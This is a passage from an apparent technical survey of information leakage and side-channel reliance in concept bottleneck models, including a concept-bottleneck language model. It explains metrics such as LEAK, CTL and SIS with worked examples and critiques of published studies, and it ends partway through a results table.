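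NEC limits how many scores a class can draw on but not what each score contains. Five scores rounded to two decimals can carry 33 bits. The limit is effective against random concepts because they cannot concentrate information about a class in a few scores, but a trained encoder can. In *If Concept Bottlenecks Are the Question, Are Foundation Models the Answer?*, Debole, Passerini and colleagues (2025) scored the VLG-CBM design's leakage at 0.02 out of 1 on birds and 0.92 on photographs of celebrities. They trained it with a sparse final layer and a fixed list of expert concepts, so sparsity alone did not prevent leakage.

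Tapli and colleagues propose a different repair: putting a non-linear step inside the concept encoder so that the two linear steps no longer merge into one. This removes the guaranteed shortcut but isn't enough to prevent leakage, because the encoder in the 2021 odd-or-even test had two non-linear layers and still leaked. They also suggest checking a list of concepts before training. Their check turns an image's similarities to all the concepts into probabilities and calculates the entropy, which is low if only a few concepts respond strongly. This can reject a list of nonsense words, but it doesn't show what a model trained on a sensible list will do.

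### Supervising concepts with the label

Irrelevant concepts give a predictor spare material to work with, so one remedy is to let each class use only the concepts that belong to it. Sun, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *Eliminating Information Leakage in Hard Concept Bottleneck Models*, asked GPT-4 to name five visible parts for each class and six descriptions of each part, which gave a two-level hierarchy of concepts such as "beak" and "pointed beak". A fixed table of ones and zeros records which concepts belong to which class. The score for class j is simply the sum of the probabilities of its concepts,

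l_j = Σ_i c_i · M_ij,

where M_ij is 1 if concept i belongs to class j. The model, SupCBM, has no trained predictor. In Havasi and colleagues' example, fur and tail belong to both cats and dogs, so they add the same amount to both totals, and the small difference between the two scores no longer helps.

SupCBM is almost as accurate as a classifier that uses the same network's unrestricted features. It identified 85.98% of birds, compared with 86.41% for the classifier. Both scored about 70.1% on photographs in 100 classes, and SupCBM was 0.8 points behind on skin lesions.

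Sun and colleagues say that their design eliminates leakage, but their evidence for this claim is weaker. Their test removes the concepts that matter most to the predictions and measures how fast accuracy falls. It assumes that a leaking model can still use the remaining concepts to predict the class. SupCBM's accuracy fell fastest, while a linear model with random concepts still had about 90% accuracy on flower photographs after losing the most important tenth of its concepts. But a fast fall shows only that the predictions depend on few concepts. SupCBM's encoder is trained partly on class labels, and each training image is treated as having only concepts from its own class's list. An encoder could therefore recognise the species first and then raise the scores of that species' concepts, as in the crow example. Removing those concepts would lower accuracy just as quickly, even though their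 scores had encoded the species.

### Surplus accuracy

Outside planted tests nobody knows in advance how well a model without leakage would do, so researchers have to estimate it. The simplest way generalises the concept oracle:

surplus = accuracy of the model − accuracy of the best predictor given the true concepts.

In the odd-or-even test, the surplus is 69 − 50 = 19 points. The planted tests validate the surplus as a score, since it is large where leakage is the only explanation and near zero for hard concepts. Anyone with annotated data can calculate it, and unlike most other scores, it measures what the model does with the leaked information, not only whether that information is there.

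A positive surplus is good evidence of leakage if the comparison predictor is flexible enough. A linear predictor would fail on Debot and Marra's XOR task even though the concepts determine the answer, and the model would appear to have a surplus only because the comparison predictor was too simple.

A surplus of zero or less is much weaker evidence of no leakage, because errors in predicting the concepts can hide leakage. With all ten concepts, Margeloiu and colleagues' oracle had an error of only 0.16 and the joint model had an error of 0.42, so the joint model does not leak by this score. Yet the same training method produced large leaks when the model had one concept at a time.

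### The F1 gap, step by step

Testing subsets of the concepts gets around part of this problem, since the oracle for a small and uninformative subset is weak and a leak has room to show. Debole and colleagues do it systematically:

1. Rank the k concepts by how strongly their true values correlate with the label, weakest first.
2. Take the first ℓ concepts on the list. Train one linear classifier to predict the label from their true values and another to predict it from the model's scores for them.
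3. Subtract the first classifier's F1 from the second's. (F1 combines false alarms and misses into one number, and 1 is perfect.) This is gap_ℓ, and a negative gap counts as zero.
4. Repeat for every ℓ from 1 to k, average the gaps, and divide by the largest average that was possible.

The formula is

LEAK = (1 / kZ) · Σ_ℓ max(gap_ℓ, 0), with Z = 1 − (1/k) · Σ_ℓ F1_true(ℓ).

Suppose there are three concepts. The true values give F1 scores of 0.50, 0.60 and 0.90 as the subset grows, and the model's scores give 0.70, 0.80 and 0.85. The gaps are 0.20, 0.20 and zero, which average 0.133. The largest possible average is 1 − 0.667 = 0.333, so LEAK is 0.133 / 0.333 = 0.40.

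The score is 0 when the model's concepts never predict the label better than the true ones, and 1 when they predict it perfectly from every subset. An ordinary concept bottleneck model trained on expert annotations scored 0.18 on synthetic pictures of 3D objects, 0.10 on birds and 0.41 on celebrity photographs, where the task was to predict gender from 39 other attributes. Models that learned their concepts from a vision-language model instead of from experts scored between 0.01 and 0.99. On the celebrity photographs, every model's concepts still predicted gender better than the true ones when all 39 were included, so some of the information came from outside the concept list.

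Both classifiers are linear, so LEAK can be too low or too high. Debole and colleagues note that it misses information that a concept score carries in a form a linear classifier can't use. A linear classifier on the true values may also be too simple to use what the true concepts contain, as in the XOR case, and this inflates the gap. LEAK is also low for models that have learned very little. The VLG-CBM design scored 0.06 on the synthetic objects, but its label predictions there were barely better than random.

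### Scores built on mutual information

Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, measure information directly instead of through accuracy. Their concepts-task leakage score for concept i is

CTL_i = max(0, [I(ĉ_i; y) − I(c_i; y)] / H(y)),

where H(y) is the entropy of the label, the number of bits needed to specify it. In the earlier example of equally many cats and dogs, all furry, a fur score that is always higher for cats has a CTL of 1, the maximum. An interconcept score compares how much two learned concepts share with how much the true ones share:

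ICL_ij = max(0, I(ĉ_i; ĉ_j) / √(H(ĉ_i)H(ĉ_j)) − I(c_i; c_j) / √(H(c_i)H(c_j))).

The overall CTL and ICL are averages over all concepts and all pairs.

To validate CTL and ICL against an independent sign of leakage, Parisini and colleagues replaced all of a model's concept scores with the true values and measured how far its accuracy fell below that of a predictor trained on true values from the start. A predictor that depends on leaked information does badly when it gets clean concepts. CTL and ICL differed between two models that both had 100% accuracy on the concepts and on the task. In the replacement test, the model with weaker concept supervision fell 67 points short, while the other did not fall short.

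Across eight settings, the correlation between CTL and this shortfall ranged from 0.49 on skin lesions to 0.84 on synthetic shapes, and was 0.72 on birds. To compute an earlier measure, the oracle impurity score, researchers train a small network for each pair of concepts to predict one from the model's representation of the other. Its correlation with the shortfall ranged from −0.06 to 0.82, and its value changed a lot when the researchers recalculated it for the same model. It was also well above zero for hard models, where CTL and ICL were close to zero.

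The researchers also used the scores to test one cause of leakage at a time. Leakage fell as λ, the weight on the concept loss, increased, but it levelled off above zero. Removing concepts from the list increased leakage in 14 of 15 comparisons, and giving a linear predictor a non-linear task increased it in 7 of 9. Logits leaked more than probabilities at high λ. These results agree with the theory, which predicts that incomplete concepts, simple predictors and expressive concept scores all increase leakage.

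Parisini and colleagues say that performance under intervention can miss leakage, which limits this validation. The correlations show that the scores track leakage that interferes with corrections, but they can't show that the scores detect other leakage.

Averaging can also hide a leak. If one of 112 bird concepts encoded the species completely and the others leaked nothing, the average CTL would rise by less than 0.01, though the leak would show in that concept's own CTL. Like the one-concept definition of task leakage, CTL misses information that exists only in a combination of concept scores.

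When a model represents a concept by a long vector, subtracting the mutual information estimate for the one-dimensional true concept from the estimate for the vector would be meaningless, because the bias in these estimates depends on the number of dimensions. Parisini and colleagues therefore drop the subtraction and compare I(ĉ_i; y)/H(y) between models. They found that this ratio rose and fell with task accuracy, while concept accuracy did not. Stronger concept supervision made each vector more informative about its own concept but also about the other concepts, so the usual advice to increase λ does not work for these models.

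### Measuring the whole layer at once

Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods*, take all the concepts together. Their measure is the information that the whole set of scores adds about the label for someone who already knows every true concept:

I(y; ĉ | c) = H(y | c) − H(y | ĉ, c).

They estimate the two terms with two classifiers, one that predicts the label from the true concepts and one that also receives the model's scores. Each term is the average of −log₂ p, where p is the probability the classifier gives the right label. For the furry cats and dogs, the first classifier can do no better than 50%, which is 1 bit. If the second gives the right animal a probability of 90%, its term is 0.15 bits, and the estimated leakage is 0.85 bits. If the scores always identify the animal, the true leakage is 1 bit, so a weak second classifier leads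 to an underestimate.

To validate their estimates, the researchers planted leaks of adjustable size in artificial data. Each example had 500 or 2,500 features. Some features determined the true concepts, and the rest affected only the concept scores and the label, so moving features from the second group to the first reduced the leak. The researchers tested 30 leak levels with three kinds of classifier. In nearly all configurations the estimates fell as the planted leak shrank, most steadily with XGBoost, a method that combines many decision trees. A few estimates were negative, which is impossible for the true quantity, so they give an idea of the noise. The test confirms the direction of the estimates but not their absolute size. Its concept scores came from a formula, and only a preliminary experiment used scores from a trained model.

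Because this measure covers the whole layer, it can detect the fur-and-tail difference that CTL misses. But it misses leakage that CTL detects when the true concepts together determine the label, because H(y | c) is then zero and so is the measure, whatever the scores contain. Parisini and colleagues found that a predictor given the full set of true bird concepts identifies the species every time. On that dataset, I(y; ĉ | c) would be zero even if the "black wings" score alone were enough to identify the species, so the result would badly mislead a reader who wants to know what that score means.

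### Penalising the surplus information

Training can penalise surplus information in each concept. Almudévar and colleagues add a loss term that reduces I(z_j; x | c_j), the information that a concept's representation z_j carries about the photograph x beyond the concept's true value c_j. For a yes-or-no concept, the term uses two target values, +3 and −3, and penalises the squared distance between the encoder's output and the correct target. The model also adds random noise to each output before passing it on. Every photograph with black wings should then produce a value near +3, and the noise blurs any small differences that remain. A weight γ sets how strict the penalty is.

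To measure the remaining leakage, the researchers left some known attributes out of the concept list. They then tested what share of the uncertainty about those attributes the concept layer removed, beyond what the true concepts already explained. The table compares an ordinary concept bottleneck model with the strictest version of the penalty. All figures are percentages.

| Dataset | Hidden information, ordinary | Hidden information, strict | Accuracy, ordinary | Accuracy, strict |
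|---|---|---|---|---|
| MPI3D (robot arm and objects) | 28.1 | 0.0 | 99.9 | 24.9 |
| Shapes3D (synthetic objects) | 18.1 | 0.0 | 100.0 | 30.1 |
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | 18.5 | 17.6 | 73.8 | 70.5 |
| CUB (birds) | 3.8 | 2.4 | 77.6 | 73.5 |
| AwA2 (animals) | 1.4 | 0.7 | 91.1 | 88.7 |

In the first two rows the concepts have little to do with the label, and models that pass on hard concepts do no better than the strict version. Nearly all of the ordinary model's accuracy there came from leakage, so losing that accuracy is the correct result. For this reason, Almudévar and colleagues argue that a drop in accuracy should not count against the method.

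That argument is less convincing for the photographs. On CIFAR-10, the strictest penalty lowered accuracy by 3.3 points and removed hardly any of the hidden information. On birds, it lowered accuracy by 4.1 points, and the reduction in hidden information was within the variation between training runs. A mild penalty did not lower accuracy on birds, but it also removed little hidden information. Almudévar and colleagues acknowledge that removing all of it remains difficult on varied data. Concept accuracy stayed almost unchanged under the penalty, falling from 96.3% to 95.8% on birds.

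### From a planted leak to a deployed model

The planted tests show that leakage can occur even when the encoder has never seen the label and the concepts are unrelated to the label, but the amount measured in one model does not carry over to another. In one experiment, Mahinpei and colleagues kept the data, the concepts and the sequential training fixed and changed only the last step of the encoder. The true concepts allowed 74.5% accuracy. A model with unbounded concept scores reached 95.9%, a surplus of about 21 points, while one that squashed its scores into the range from 0 to 1 reached 89.5%, a surplus of 15.

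The scores can be applied to a real model only if its data is labelled with the true concepts. Models that take their concepts from a vision-language model usually don't have labelled data, because they are built that way to avoid annotation. Parisini and colleagues suggest testing those designs on annotated datasets first. This would help to choose a design, but it would not measure leakage in a model later trained on other data.

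Apart from surplus accuracy, the scores measure what a predictor could extract from the concept layer. The deployed predictor may ignore some of that information, or it may rely heavily on a leak that looks small on average. Measuring how much a given model relies on leaked information requires ablation or intervention on that model.

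## Ablation tests: how far models rely on an explicit side channel

A side channel that designers built deliberately is a separate component, so researchers can switch it off and count how many of the model's answers change. They can therefore test it more directly than a leak inside the concept scores.

Designers accept such a channel because a model limited to an incomplete list of concepts can be much less accurate. In *Residual Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026), Marcou, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues kept only 9 of the 85 concepts in a collection of animal photographs. A model that passed only those nine to its predictor, as hard (yes-or-no) concepts, named 68.2% of the animals correctly. A linear classifier given the true values of the nine concepts reached 76.2%. A model with 20 unlabelled variables beside the concepts reached 91.8%, less than a percentage point below an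 ordinary network. Similarly, in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026), removing the residual term from a language model built on concept variables sharply reduced its capability.

Missing concepts are only one reason that models with hard concepts fall behind. Havasi and colleagues found a gap on birds even with the full list of concepts, because an encoder that predicts each concept separately can produce impossible combinations, such as fur with scales. Their alternative predicts the concepts one after another, taking the earlier ones into account. Without a side channel, it raised the share of birds with every concept right from 68.0% to 81.4% and species accuracy from 79.5% to 81.7%. A soft, jointly trained model with very little weight on the concepts reached 82.1% species accuracy but got every concept right on only 0.1% of birds.

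### Embeddings, rule selectors and corrections

The simplest side channel is an embedding, a list of unlabelled numbers that the predictor receives alongside the concepts. Concept embedding models instead compute two vectors for each concept, one for its presence and one for its absence, and mix them in proportion to the concept's score. Debot and Marra count these vectors as a side channel too, because the model computes them from the photograph and no human label fixes what they mean.

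The Concept Memory Reasoner, which Debot and Marra helped develop, learns a list of logic rules, such as "webbed feet and a flat beak mean a duck". For each photograph, a neural network called the rule selector picks one rule, and the model applies it to the concepts. People can read the concepts and the rule but not the reason for picking it. A choice among 20 rules can carry up to 4.3 bits of information. If one rule always outputs "yes" and another always outputs "no", the choice alone can determine the answer.

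The Deep Concept Reasoner produces a new rule for each input. Debot and Marra imagine a case in which five concepts are all true and the right answer is "yes". The side channel could supply the rule "yes if all five are true", "yes if the first is true", or just "yes". All three give the right answer, but the last doesn't use the concepts.

The third form is a correction added to the concept-based score:

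score = f(c) + g(z),

where f uses only the concepts c and g uses only the side channel z. *Incremental Residual Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) trains f first, freezes it, and then trains g to make up the shortfall. People can see how large the correction is, but a large enough one can reverse any answer that f gives.

### The Sidechannel Independence Score

Debot and Marra fit all these designs into one model:

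p(y | x) = Σ p(c | x) · p(z | x) · p(y | c, z),

where the sum runs over all values of c and z. The photograph x determines the concepts and the side channel, and the predictor p(y | c, z) combines them. This is the default mode. In bottleneck mode, p(z) replaces p(z | x), so the side channel no longer depends on the photograph. The Sidechannel Independence Score (SIS) is the share of inputs for which both modes give the same answer.

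Suppose a model uses one hard concept, webbed feet (c), and one side-channel activation (z) to decide whether a bird is a waterbird. It answers "yes" when c + 2z − 1.5 is above zero. Switching the channel off means setting z to its average, 0.5.

| Photograph | c | z | Channel on | Channel off | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.9 | 1.3 (yes) | 0.5 (yes) | unchanged |
| B | 1 | 0.1 | −0.3 (no) | 0.5 (yes) | changed |
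| C | 0 | 0.9 | 0.3 (yes) | −0.5 (no) | changed |
| D | 0 | 0.1 | −1.3 (no) | −0.5 (no) | unchanged |

Two of the four answers stay the same, so the SIS is 50%. If the model used c + 0.5z − 0.75 instead, all four would stay the same and the SIS would be 100%.

With the channel on, the model in the table answers "yes" exactly when z is high, whatever the bird's feet look like. It therefore relies on the channel for every photograph, even though its SIS is 50%. Turning the channel off leaves the answers for photographs A and D unchanged only because the concept happens to agree with the channel in those two cases.

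Lopsided answers make such agreement more common. If a model answers "no" 90% of the time with the channel on and always answers "no" with it off, its SIS is 90% even though the concepts do nothing. For the same reason, Debot and Marra used a stricter version of the score when the task was to add two digits. Each of the 19 possible sums has its own yes-or-no output. If a model predicts 7 in one mode and 8 in the other, 17 of the 19 outputs still match, so the stricter version requires all of them to match.

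The SIS on a test set is also only an estimate. By Hoeffding's inequality, the chance that it is off by at least ε is no more than 2e^(−2nε²), where n is the number of test cases. Debot and Marra give the example of a SIS of 60% on 1,000 cases and state a 95% confidence interval of 58% to 62%. That is too narrow. Setting 2e^(−2000ε²) equal to 0.05 gives

ε = √(ln 40 / 2000) ≈ 0.043,

so the interval runs from about 55.7% to 64.3%. Getting it down to 2 points either side would take about 4,600 cases.

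### Models use the channel even when they don't need it

Debot and Marra tested five designs on two datasets. CelebA has about 200,000 celebrity photographs, and the task was to predict whether a face had been labelled male, young or attractive from its other attributes, such as blond hair, which do not determine those labels. In MNIST-Addition, the task was to add two handwritten digits. The concepts are the values of the two digits, which completely determine the sum. To limit leakage, the researchers used hard concepts and prevented the label loss from changing the concept predictions.

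Models trained only for accuracy had low SIS values on both datasets. This included digit-addition models whose predictor was a neural network, which could have learned to add from the concepts alone. A model can therefore rely heavily on a side channel it doesn't need. Ordinary training doesn't favor the concepts when the channel works equally well, and the channel can do better when the concept predictions contain mistakes.

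Correcting a model's concepts can help less when the side channel is larger. Marcou and colleagues corrected concepts by hand in a bird-classification model that had only 22 of them. With a side channel of 20 variables, accuracy rose as they corrected more concepts. With 500, accuracy hardly changed unless the training loss had also penalised wrong answers given after corrections.

### Penalising reliance

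To reduce reliance on the channel, Debot and Marra penalise the difference between the two modes during training. They subtract β · D from the quantity that training maximises, where D measures how far apart the two modes' probabilities are and β sets the strength of the penalty. On the digit sums, models with neural predictors could then be highly accurate while hardly using the channel, so their earlier reliance on it was avoidable.

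The penalty reduced accuracy only slightly in the one comparison on faces for which the researchers give exact figures. The most accurate linear model reached 84.94% without the penalty and 84.75% with it. Without the penalty, many of the largest weights for predicting "young" were on side-channel activations that nobody could interpret, whereas the largest weights with it were on concepts such as grey hair.

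This comparison picks the most accurate model of each kind, so it doesn't give the cost of removing all reliance. When concepts are incomplete, that cost has a lower limit. If a model's accuracy is a with the channel on and b with it off, at least a − b of its answers must change, so

SIS ≤ 1 − (a − b).

In the animal task with nine concepts, accuracy was 91.8% with a side channel of extra variables, while a linear classifier on the true concepts reached 76.2%. If switching off the channel leaves a model at 76.2%, at least 15.6% of its answers must change. A penalty can lower that minimum only by reducing the model's accuracy with the channel on or by improving its predictions from the concepts alone.

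### Readable variables and readable rules

The penalty hurt models with simple prediction rules more. On the digit sums, the linear models were either very accurate and completely dependent on the channel, or independent of it and very inaccurate. As in the XOR example, a weighted sum of the concepts cannot express the task.

When the side channel is on, people can follow the rule that these linear models use but can't interpret the variables it depends on. Debot and Marra describe an extreme case in which a linear predictor puts all its weight on a single side-channel activation. The rule is very simple, but nobody can tell why the model gave its answer.

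The Concept Memory Reasoner has a list of logic rules, which can in principle combine readable rules with readable variables. On its own, the model failed to learn useful rules for addition. Debot and Marra then gave it rules from decision trees fitted to the true concepts and let it learn three more. It became almost perfectly accurate and hardly relied on the side channel. The conflict between readable rules and readable variables was therefore partly a failure of training. The list still gets long, because even a single sum such as 9 can come from ten different pairs of digits.

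### Dropping the channel during training

Another way to encourage a model to use its concepts is dropout, which here means switching off the whole side channel at random during training. *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (Kalampalikis, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) recommends switching it off about 80% of the time. The predictor then has to learn to predict from the concepts alone, but it can still use the channel when it is on.

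They tested this on small pictures of clothing, with eight broad categories such as "tops" as the concepts. A linear classifier given the true concepts was 60% accurate. Their model reached 57.1% without a side channel and 92.4% with one, and the second figure almost matches an ordinary network. The channel supplies one number for each class. Those numbers hardly varied for trousers and dresses, which the concepts already identify, but varied a lot for shirts and T-shirts, which they don't. This suggests that the channel mostly added information the concepts lacked.

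Kalampalikis and colleagues measure reliance with Concept Channel Importance (CCI), the share of the model's predictive success that they credit to the concepts. They divide the credit using Shapley values, a method from game theory. The concepts' credit is the average of what they add on their own and what they add when the channel is already available. For example, if the concepts alone reduce the prediction error by 0.6, the channel alone by 0.8, and both together by 0.9, the concepts' credit is (0.6 + 0.1)/2 = 0.35 and the channel's is (0.8 + 0.3)/2 = 0.55. The CCI is then 0.35/0.90, or about 0.39.

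More dropout raised the CCI and made corrections to the concepts more effective. The researchers consider a model interpretable if its CCI is above 0.5. On birds, a model with 80% dropout stayed above 0.5 after losing about 90% of its concepts, while one with 10% dropout fell below 0.5 after losing about 40%.

This threshold is lenient. The clothing model was 92.4% accurate. If its concepts alone allow at most about 60% accuracy, switching off the side channel must change at least 32% of its answers. Yet Kalampalikis and colleagues chose a dropout rate high enough for the model to count as interpretable.

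Debot and Marra compared their penalty with dropout on CelebA, using a model whose side channel is an embedding. Dropout raised the SIS only as far as it could without reducing accuracy, and the penalty raised it further. A version of the added-correction design in which the concept-based part learns to predict the label by itself raised the SIS only slightly. Both alternatives train a model to do well without the channel, but neither penalises answers that change when the channel is on. The comparison covers one design on one dataset, and the researchers built their own versions of both alternatives.

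### The completeness score

An older measure starts from the concepts. The completeness score of Havasi and colleagues is

C = I(y; c) / I(y; c, x),

the information the concepts carry about the label, divided by the information that the concepts and the input carry together. It is 1 when the input adds nothing to the concepts and 0 when the concepts say nothing about the label.

C is estimated by training a small network to predict the side channel's values from the concepts, then comparing the model's label predictions using these values with those using the real ones. Suppose the label carries 1 bit of information. If 0.6 bits of uncertainty about the label remain with the predicted values and 0.2 bits with the real ones, C is (1 − 0.6)/(1 − 0.2) = 0.5.

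Havasi and colleagues measured C on bird photographs and on hospital records, where the model predicted an early-warning score for patient deterioration. In both cases C rose towards 1 as they added concepts. On birds it reached 1 while further concepts were still improving predictions made from the true concept values. They attribute this to concepts that describe things the photograph doesn't show, such as the colour of a hidden belly. Knowing that colour helps to identify the bird, but a side channel computed only from the photograph can't supply it.

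The completeness score and the SIS can give opposite results. Suppose the concepts determine whether a bird is a waterbird, half of the birds are waterbirds, and the predictor uses only one side-channel activation, which encodes the answer. The concepts are enough to predict that activation every time, so C is 1. Replacing the activation with a constant gives every bird the same answer, so the SIS is 50%, the lowest it can be here. Debot and Marra object that the completeness score can be perfect for a model that ignores its concept layer, provided the channel holds only information that the concepts also contain.

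The opposite can happen too. Suppose "yes" and "no" are equally common overall, and the concepts make one of them 75% likely for each photograph. The channel then splits the photographs into two equal groups. The answer favored by the concepts is 99% likely in one group and 51% likely in the other. The channel never changes an answer, so the SIS is 100%. But it supplies more than half of the model's information about the label, so C is only about 0.41. This matters if people act on the model's confidence as well as its answer.

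The completeness score is therefore better for judging whether the list of concepts needs extending, and the SIS is better for judging whether a model's answers depend on its channel.

### What to put in the channel's place

The replacement value can change the result of an ablation test. Ideally, the SIS averages predictions over all channel values in the training data. That takes too long for embeddings, so for models trained without the penalty, Debot and Marra used a single average embedding.

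That average may be a value that no photograph produces. Suppose a channel activation is −1 for half the photographs and +1 for the other half, and the predictor uses only its square. The square is always 1, so it gives the predictor no information about the photograph. But the average activation is 0, and its square is 0, an input the predictor has never received. Its answers may therefore change even though it wasn't relying on any information in the channel.

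Models trained with the penalty had an easier test because they learned and used their replacement value during training. This may explain some of the difference in SIS between the two groups. Dropout similarly exposes a model to a channel set to zero during training.

Real channel values taken at random from other photographs would avoid the artificial average, but they can still produce strange combinations, such as a crow's concepts with a duck's channel. The guesses that Havasi and colleagues use fit the concepts better, but they let the channel keep processing information from the concepts in a form nobody can read. With these guesses, the linear model in the XOR example would pass the test perfectly, even though it cannot solve the task without its channel.

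### Leaks that remain with the channel off

Switching off a side channel does not remove leakage in the remaining concepts. In another version of their experiment with three independent coordinates, Mahinpei and colleagues gave the model a side channel, a spare unlabelled unit, to learn the missing concept. The spare unit did not reliably learn it and sometimes carried information about the other two concepts, and the labelled units still leaked.

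A model with no side channel has a SIS of 100% by definition. That includes the linear classifiers that Tapli and colleagues built on random strings.

A penalty on the channel could make leakage worse. If the concept scores are soft and training is joint, a model can lower the penalty by moving the missing information out of the channel and into the scores. The SIS would rise, but people would understand no better what the answer depends on. Debot and Marra guarded against this by using hard concepts and not using the label loss to train the concept predictions. A model with a high SIS but without such precautions needs a separate test for leakage.

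## Adversarial and statistical methods for separating the channels

Penalties on reliance act on a model's answers, while other methods act on what the unlabelled channel contains. The channel should hold what the concepts leave out, such as beak shape, but not a second copy of the concepts, because editing a concept may then not change the output. *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) calls this goal localisation, meaning that all the information about a known concept should be in that concept's own representation and none in the unlabelled channel.

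To look for a copy, designers train a classifier or compute a statistic that measures dependence. They then train the channel to make the classifier fail or to lower the statistic.

### A language model with an adversary

Sun, Oikarinen and colleagues (2024), in *Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models*, added a concept layer to Llama 3 8B, an open language model. A handful of concepts cannot determine the next word of a text, so the model also needs an unlabelled channel. It produces each token in four steps:

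1. The language model turns the text so far into a list of activations.
2. The concept layer turns these activations into one score per concept and sets negative scores to zero.
3. A parallel "unsupervised" layer turns the same activations into a second list of numbers, which have no labels.
4. A final linear layer combines both lists into a logit for every token in the vocabulary, and a softmax function turns the logits into probabilities.

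During training, a linear classifier (the adversary) tries to predict the concept from the unsupervised layer. The total loss is

L = L_c + L_t + L_d + L_e + λR(W).

- L_c is the error of the concept scores against the text's concept label.
- L_t is the usual error in predicting the next token.
- L_d is the adversary's error. It trains only the adversary.
- L_e is Σ p log p, where p is the probability the adversary gives each concept. It trains the unsupervised layer and the language model beneath it. With four concepts, L_e is 0 when the adversary is certain and falls to its minimum of −1.39 when the adversary gives each concept 25%.
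- R(W) penalises large weights between the concept scores and the tokens.

The developers discard the adversary after training.

L_e rewards the unsupervised layer for making the adversary's probabilities uniform. Rewarding the layer whenever the adversary was wrong would give it an incentive to make an adversary with two possible answers wrong every time. Anyone could then recover the concept by reversing the adversary's answers.

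### Steerability with and without the adversary

The concepts in the experiments were the class labels of four text collections: positive or negative for film reviews (SST2) and Yelp reviews, four topics for AGNews, and 14 categories for DBpedia. The researchers set one concept score to 100 and the others to 0, then let the model write passages of 100 tokens without a prompt. Steerability is the share of passages that a separate classifier assigned to the chosen class. If the settings had no effect, steerability averaged over the classes would be one divided by the number of classes, whatever the model tended to write about.

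The table also gives perplexity, which measures how surprising another language model finds the text. Lower is more fluent.

| Collection | Chance | Steerability, no adversary | Steerability, adversary | Perplexity, no adversary | Perplexity, adversary |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST2 | 0.50 | 0.57 | 0.82 | 59.2 | 116.2 |
| Yelp | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.95 | 12.4 | 13.0 |
| AGNews | 0.25 | 0.52 | 0.85 | 17.9 | 18.3 |
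| DBpedia | 0.07 | 0.21 | 0.76 | 35.1 | 37.6 |

The adversary greatly increased steerability on every dataset. On DBpedia, it raised steerability from 15% to 74% of the way from chance to a perfect score. Without the adversary, the model scored close to chance on SST2, but twice chance on AGNews and three times chance on DBpedia, so its concept scores did have some influence. Sun, Oikarinen and colleagues describe this model as close to random, which is fair only for SST2.

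Concept accuracy did not reveal the problem, because a concept layer can be almost perfectly accurate even when the output depends little on it. On SST2, the concept layer correctly identified the sentiment of a text 96.4% of the time with the adversary and 96.8% without it.

The adversary also nearly doubled perplexity on SST2, to above the 84.7 of an ordinary fine-tuned model, though it barely raised it on the other three datasets. The researchers consider small differences unimportant because text that lacks fluency can reach about 500, but the increase on SST2 is not small. Versions built on two other language models had steerability between 0.62 and 0.93, with no comparison to versions that lack the adversary.

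High steerability shows that a person can control the text through the concept layer, but it is weaker evidence that the unsupervised layer holds no copy of the concepts. The final layer adds the contributions of both, so a concept score of 100 may outweigh a copy that would matter at ordinary values.

### Concept targets that contain the answer

Sun, Oikarinen and colleagues also built a version that classifies texts. It has no unlabelled channel and needs no adversary, but its training lets information about the answer leak into the concepts themselves.

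The researchers had ChatGPT list concepts typical of each class, such as "overpriced" for negative restaurant reviews. A sentence-embedding model then scored how similar each training text was to each concept. To correct errors in these scores before training the concept layer, they kept a score only if it was positive and the concept came from the list for the text's true class, and set all other scores to zero.

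Suppose a reviewer praises the lobster, complains about the price and gives a negative rating. The correction sets the target for "amazing flavors" to zero because that concept is on the positive list, even though the reviewer praised the food. After this correction, any target above zero reveals the class. To match such targets, an encoder has to predict the class before it scores the concepts, much as the bird encoder recognises a crow and then fills in a crow's features.

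The correction raised accuracy on Yelp from 93.1% to 98.1%, slightly above the 97.8% of an ordinary fine-tuned model. The researchers attribute the gain to better concept scores. But writing the label into the targets would also raise accuracy, so the result doesn't show that the listed concepts are sufficient for the task.

The concept scores kept some of the meaning their names suggest. Disabling the "overpriced" concept changed 2,726 test predictions from negative to positive, and another language model judged that 79% of those reviews described something as overpriced. That figure would be more informative alongside the percentage for all negative reviews.

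### Decorrelation, whitening and mutual information

In *Benchmarking and Enhancing Disentanglement in Concept-Residual Models*, Zabounidis, Oguntola and colleagues (2023) compared three statistical methods for image classifiers with a residual channel. They trained the predictor on true concepts and did not let the label loss change the concept layer. This kept label information out of the concept scores, so the comparison is about the residual.

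The simplest method is a decorrelation loss. For a batch of b images, with the concepts in a matrix C and the residual activations in a matrix R, it computes

Cov = CᵀR / b

and penalises the squares of the entries. An entry is large when a concept and a residual activation tend to rise and fall together. The published formula skips entries whose row and column numbers are equal. Those entries have no special meaning in this matrix, so the omission may be a slip.

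Iterative normalisation changes the network instead of the loss. It joins the concepts and the residual into one list X and whitens it:

X′ = D Λ^(−1/2) Dᵀ (X − μ),

where μ is the average of X, and D and Λ hold the eigenvectors and eigenvalues of its covariance matrix. After complete whitening, every variable has a variance of 1 and no two variables are correlated. Complete whitening can disturb training, so the method runs only a few rounds of an approximation and leaves some correlation behind. It also removes correlations between the concepts, such as that between black wings and a black tail, which the separation does not require.

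Both methods detect only linear relationships. Mutual information covers every kind, but it has to be estimated. Zabounidis and colleagues trained a network q to predict the residual r from the concepts c and then minimised

average of log q(r | c) over real pairs − average of log q(r | c) over mismatched pairs.

A mismatched pair takes its concepts from one image and its residual from another. If the concepts carry no information about the residual, the pairing makes no difference and the result is zero.

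Suppose the residual is a single bit that agrees with a concept 90% of the time, and q has learned this. The average base-2 log-probability under q is −0.47 for real pairs and −1.74 for mismatched pairs, so the estimate is 1.27 bits, while the true mutual information is 0.53 bits. The estimate is an upper bound when q is accurate but can be too low when q is poor, so this method also depends on how well a network has learned to find the copy.

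The researchers tested the methods on bird images and on CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs with 20 broad groups of five classes each. For CIFAR-100, the group served as the concept. The table gives accuracy after each of three changes: replacing the model's concepts with the true ones, replacing them with those of a random other image, and replacing the residual with that of a random image.

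| Method | CIFAR-100, true concepts | CIFAR-100, random concepts | Birds, true concepts | Birds, random concepts | Birds, random residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No residual | 20% | 1% | 99% | 2% | – |
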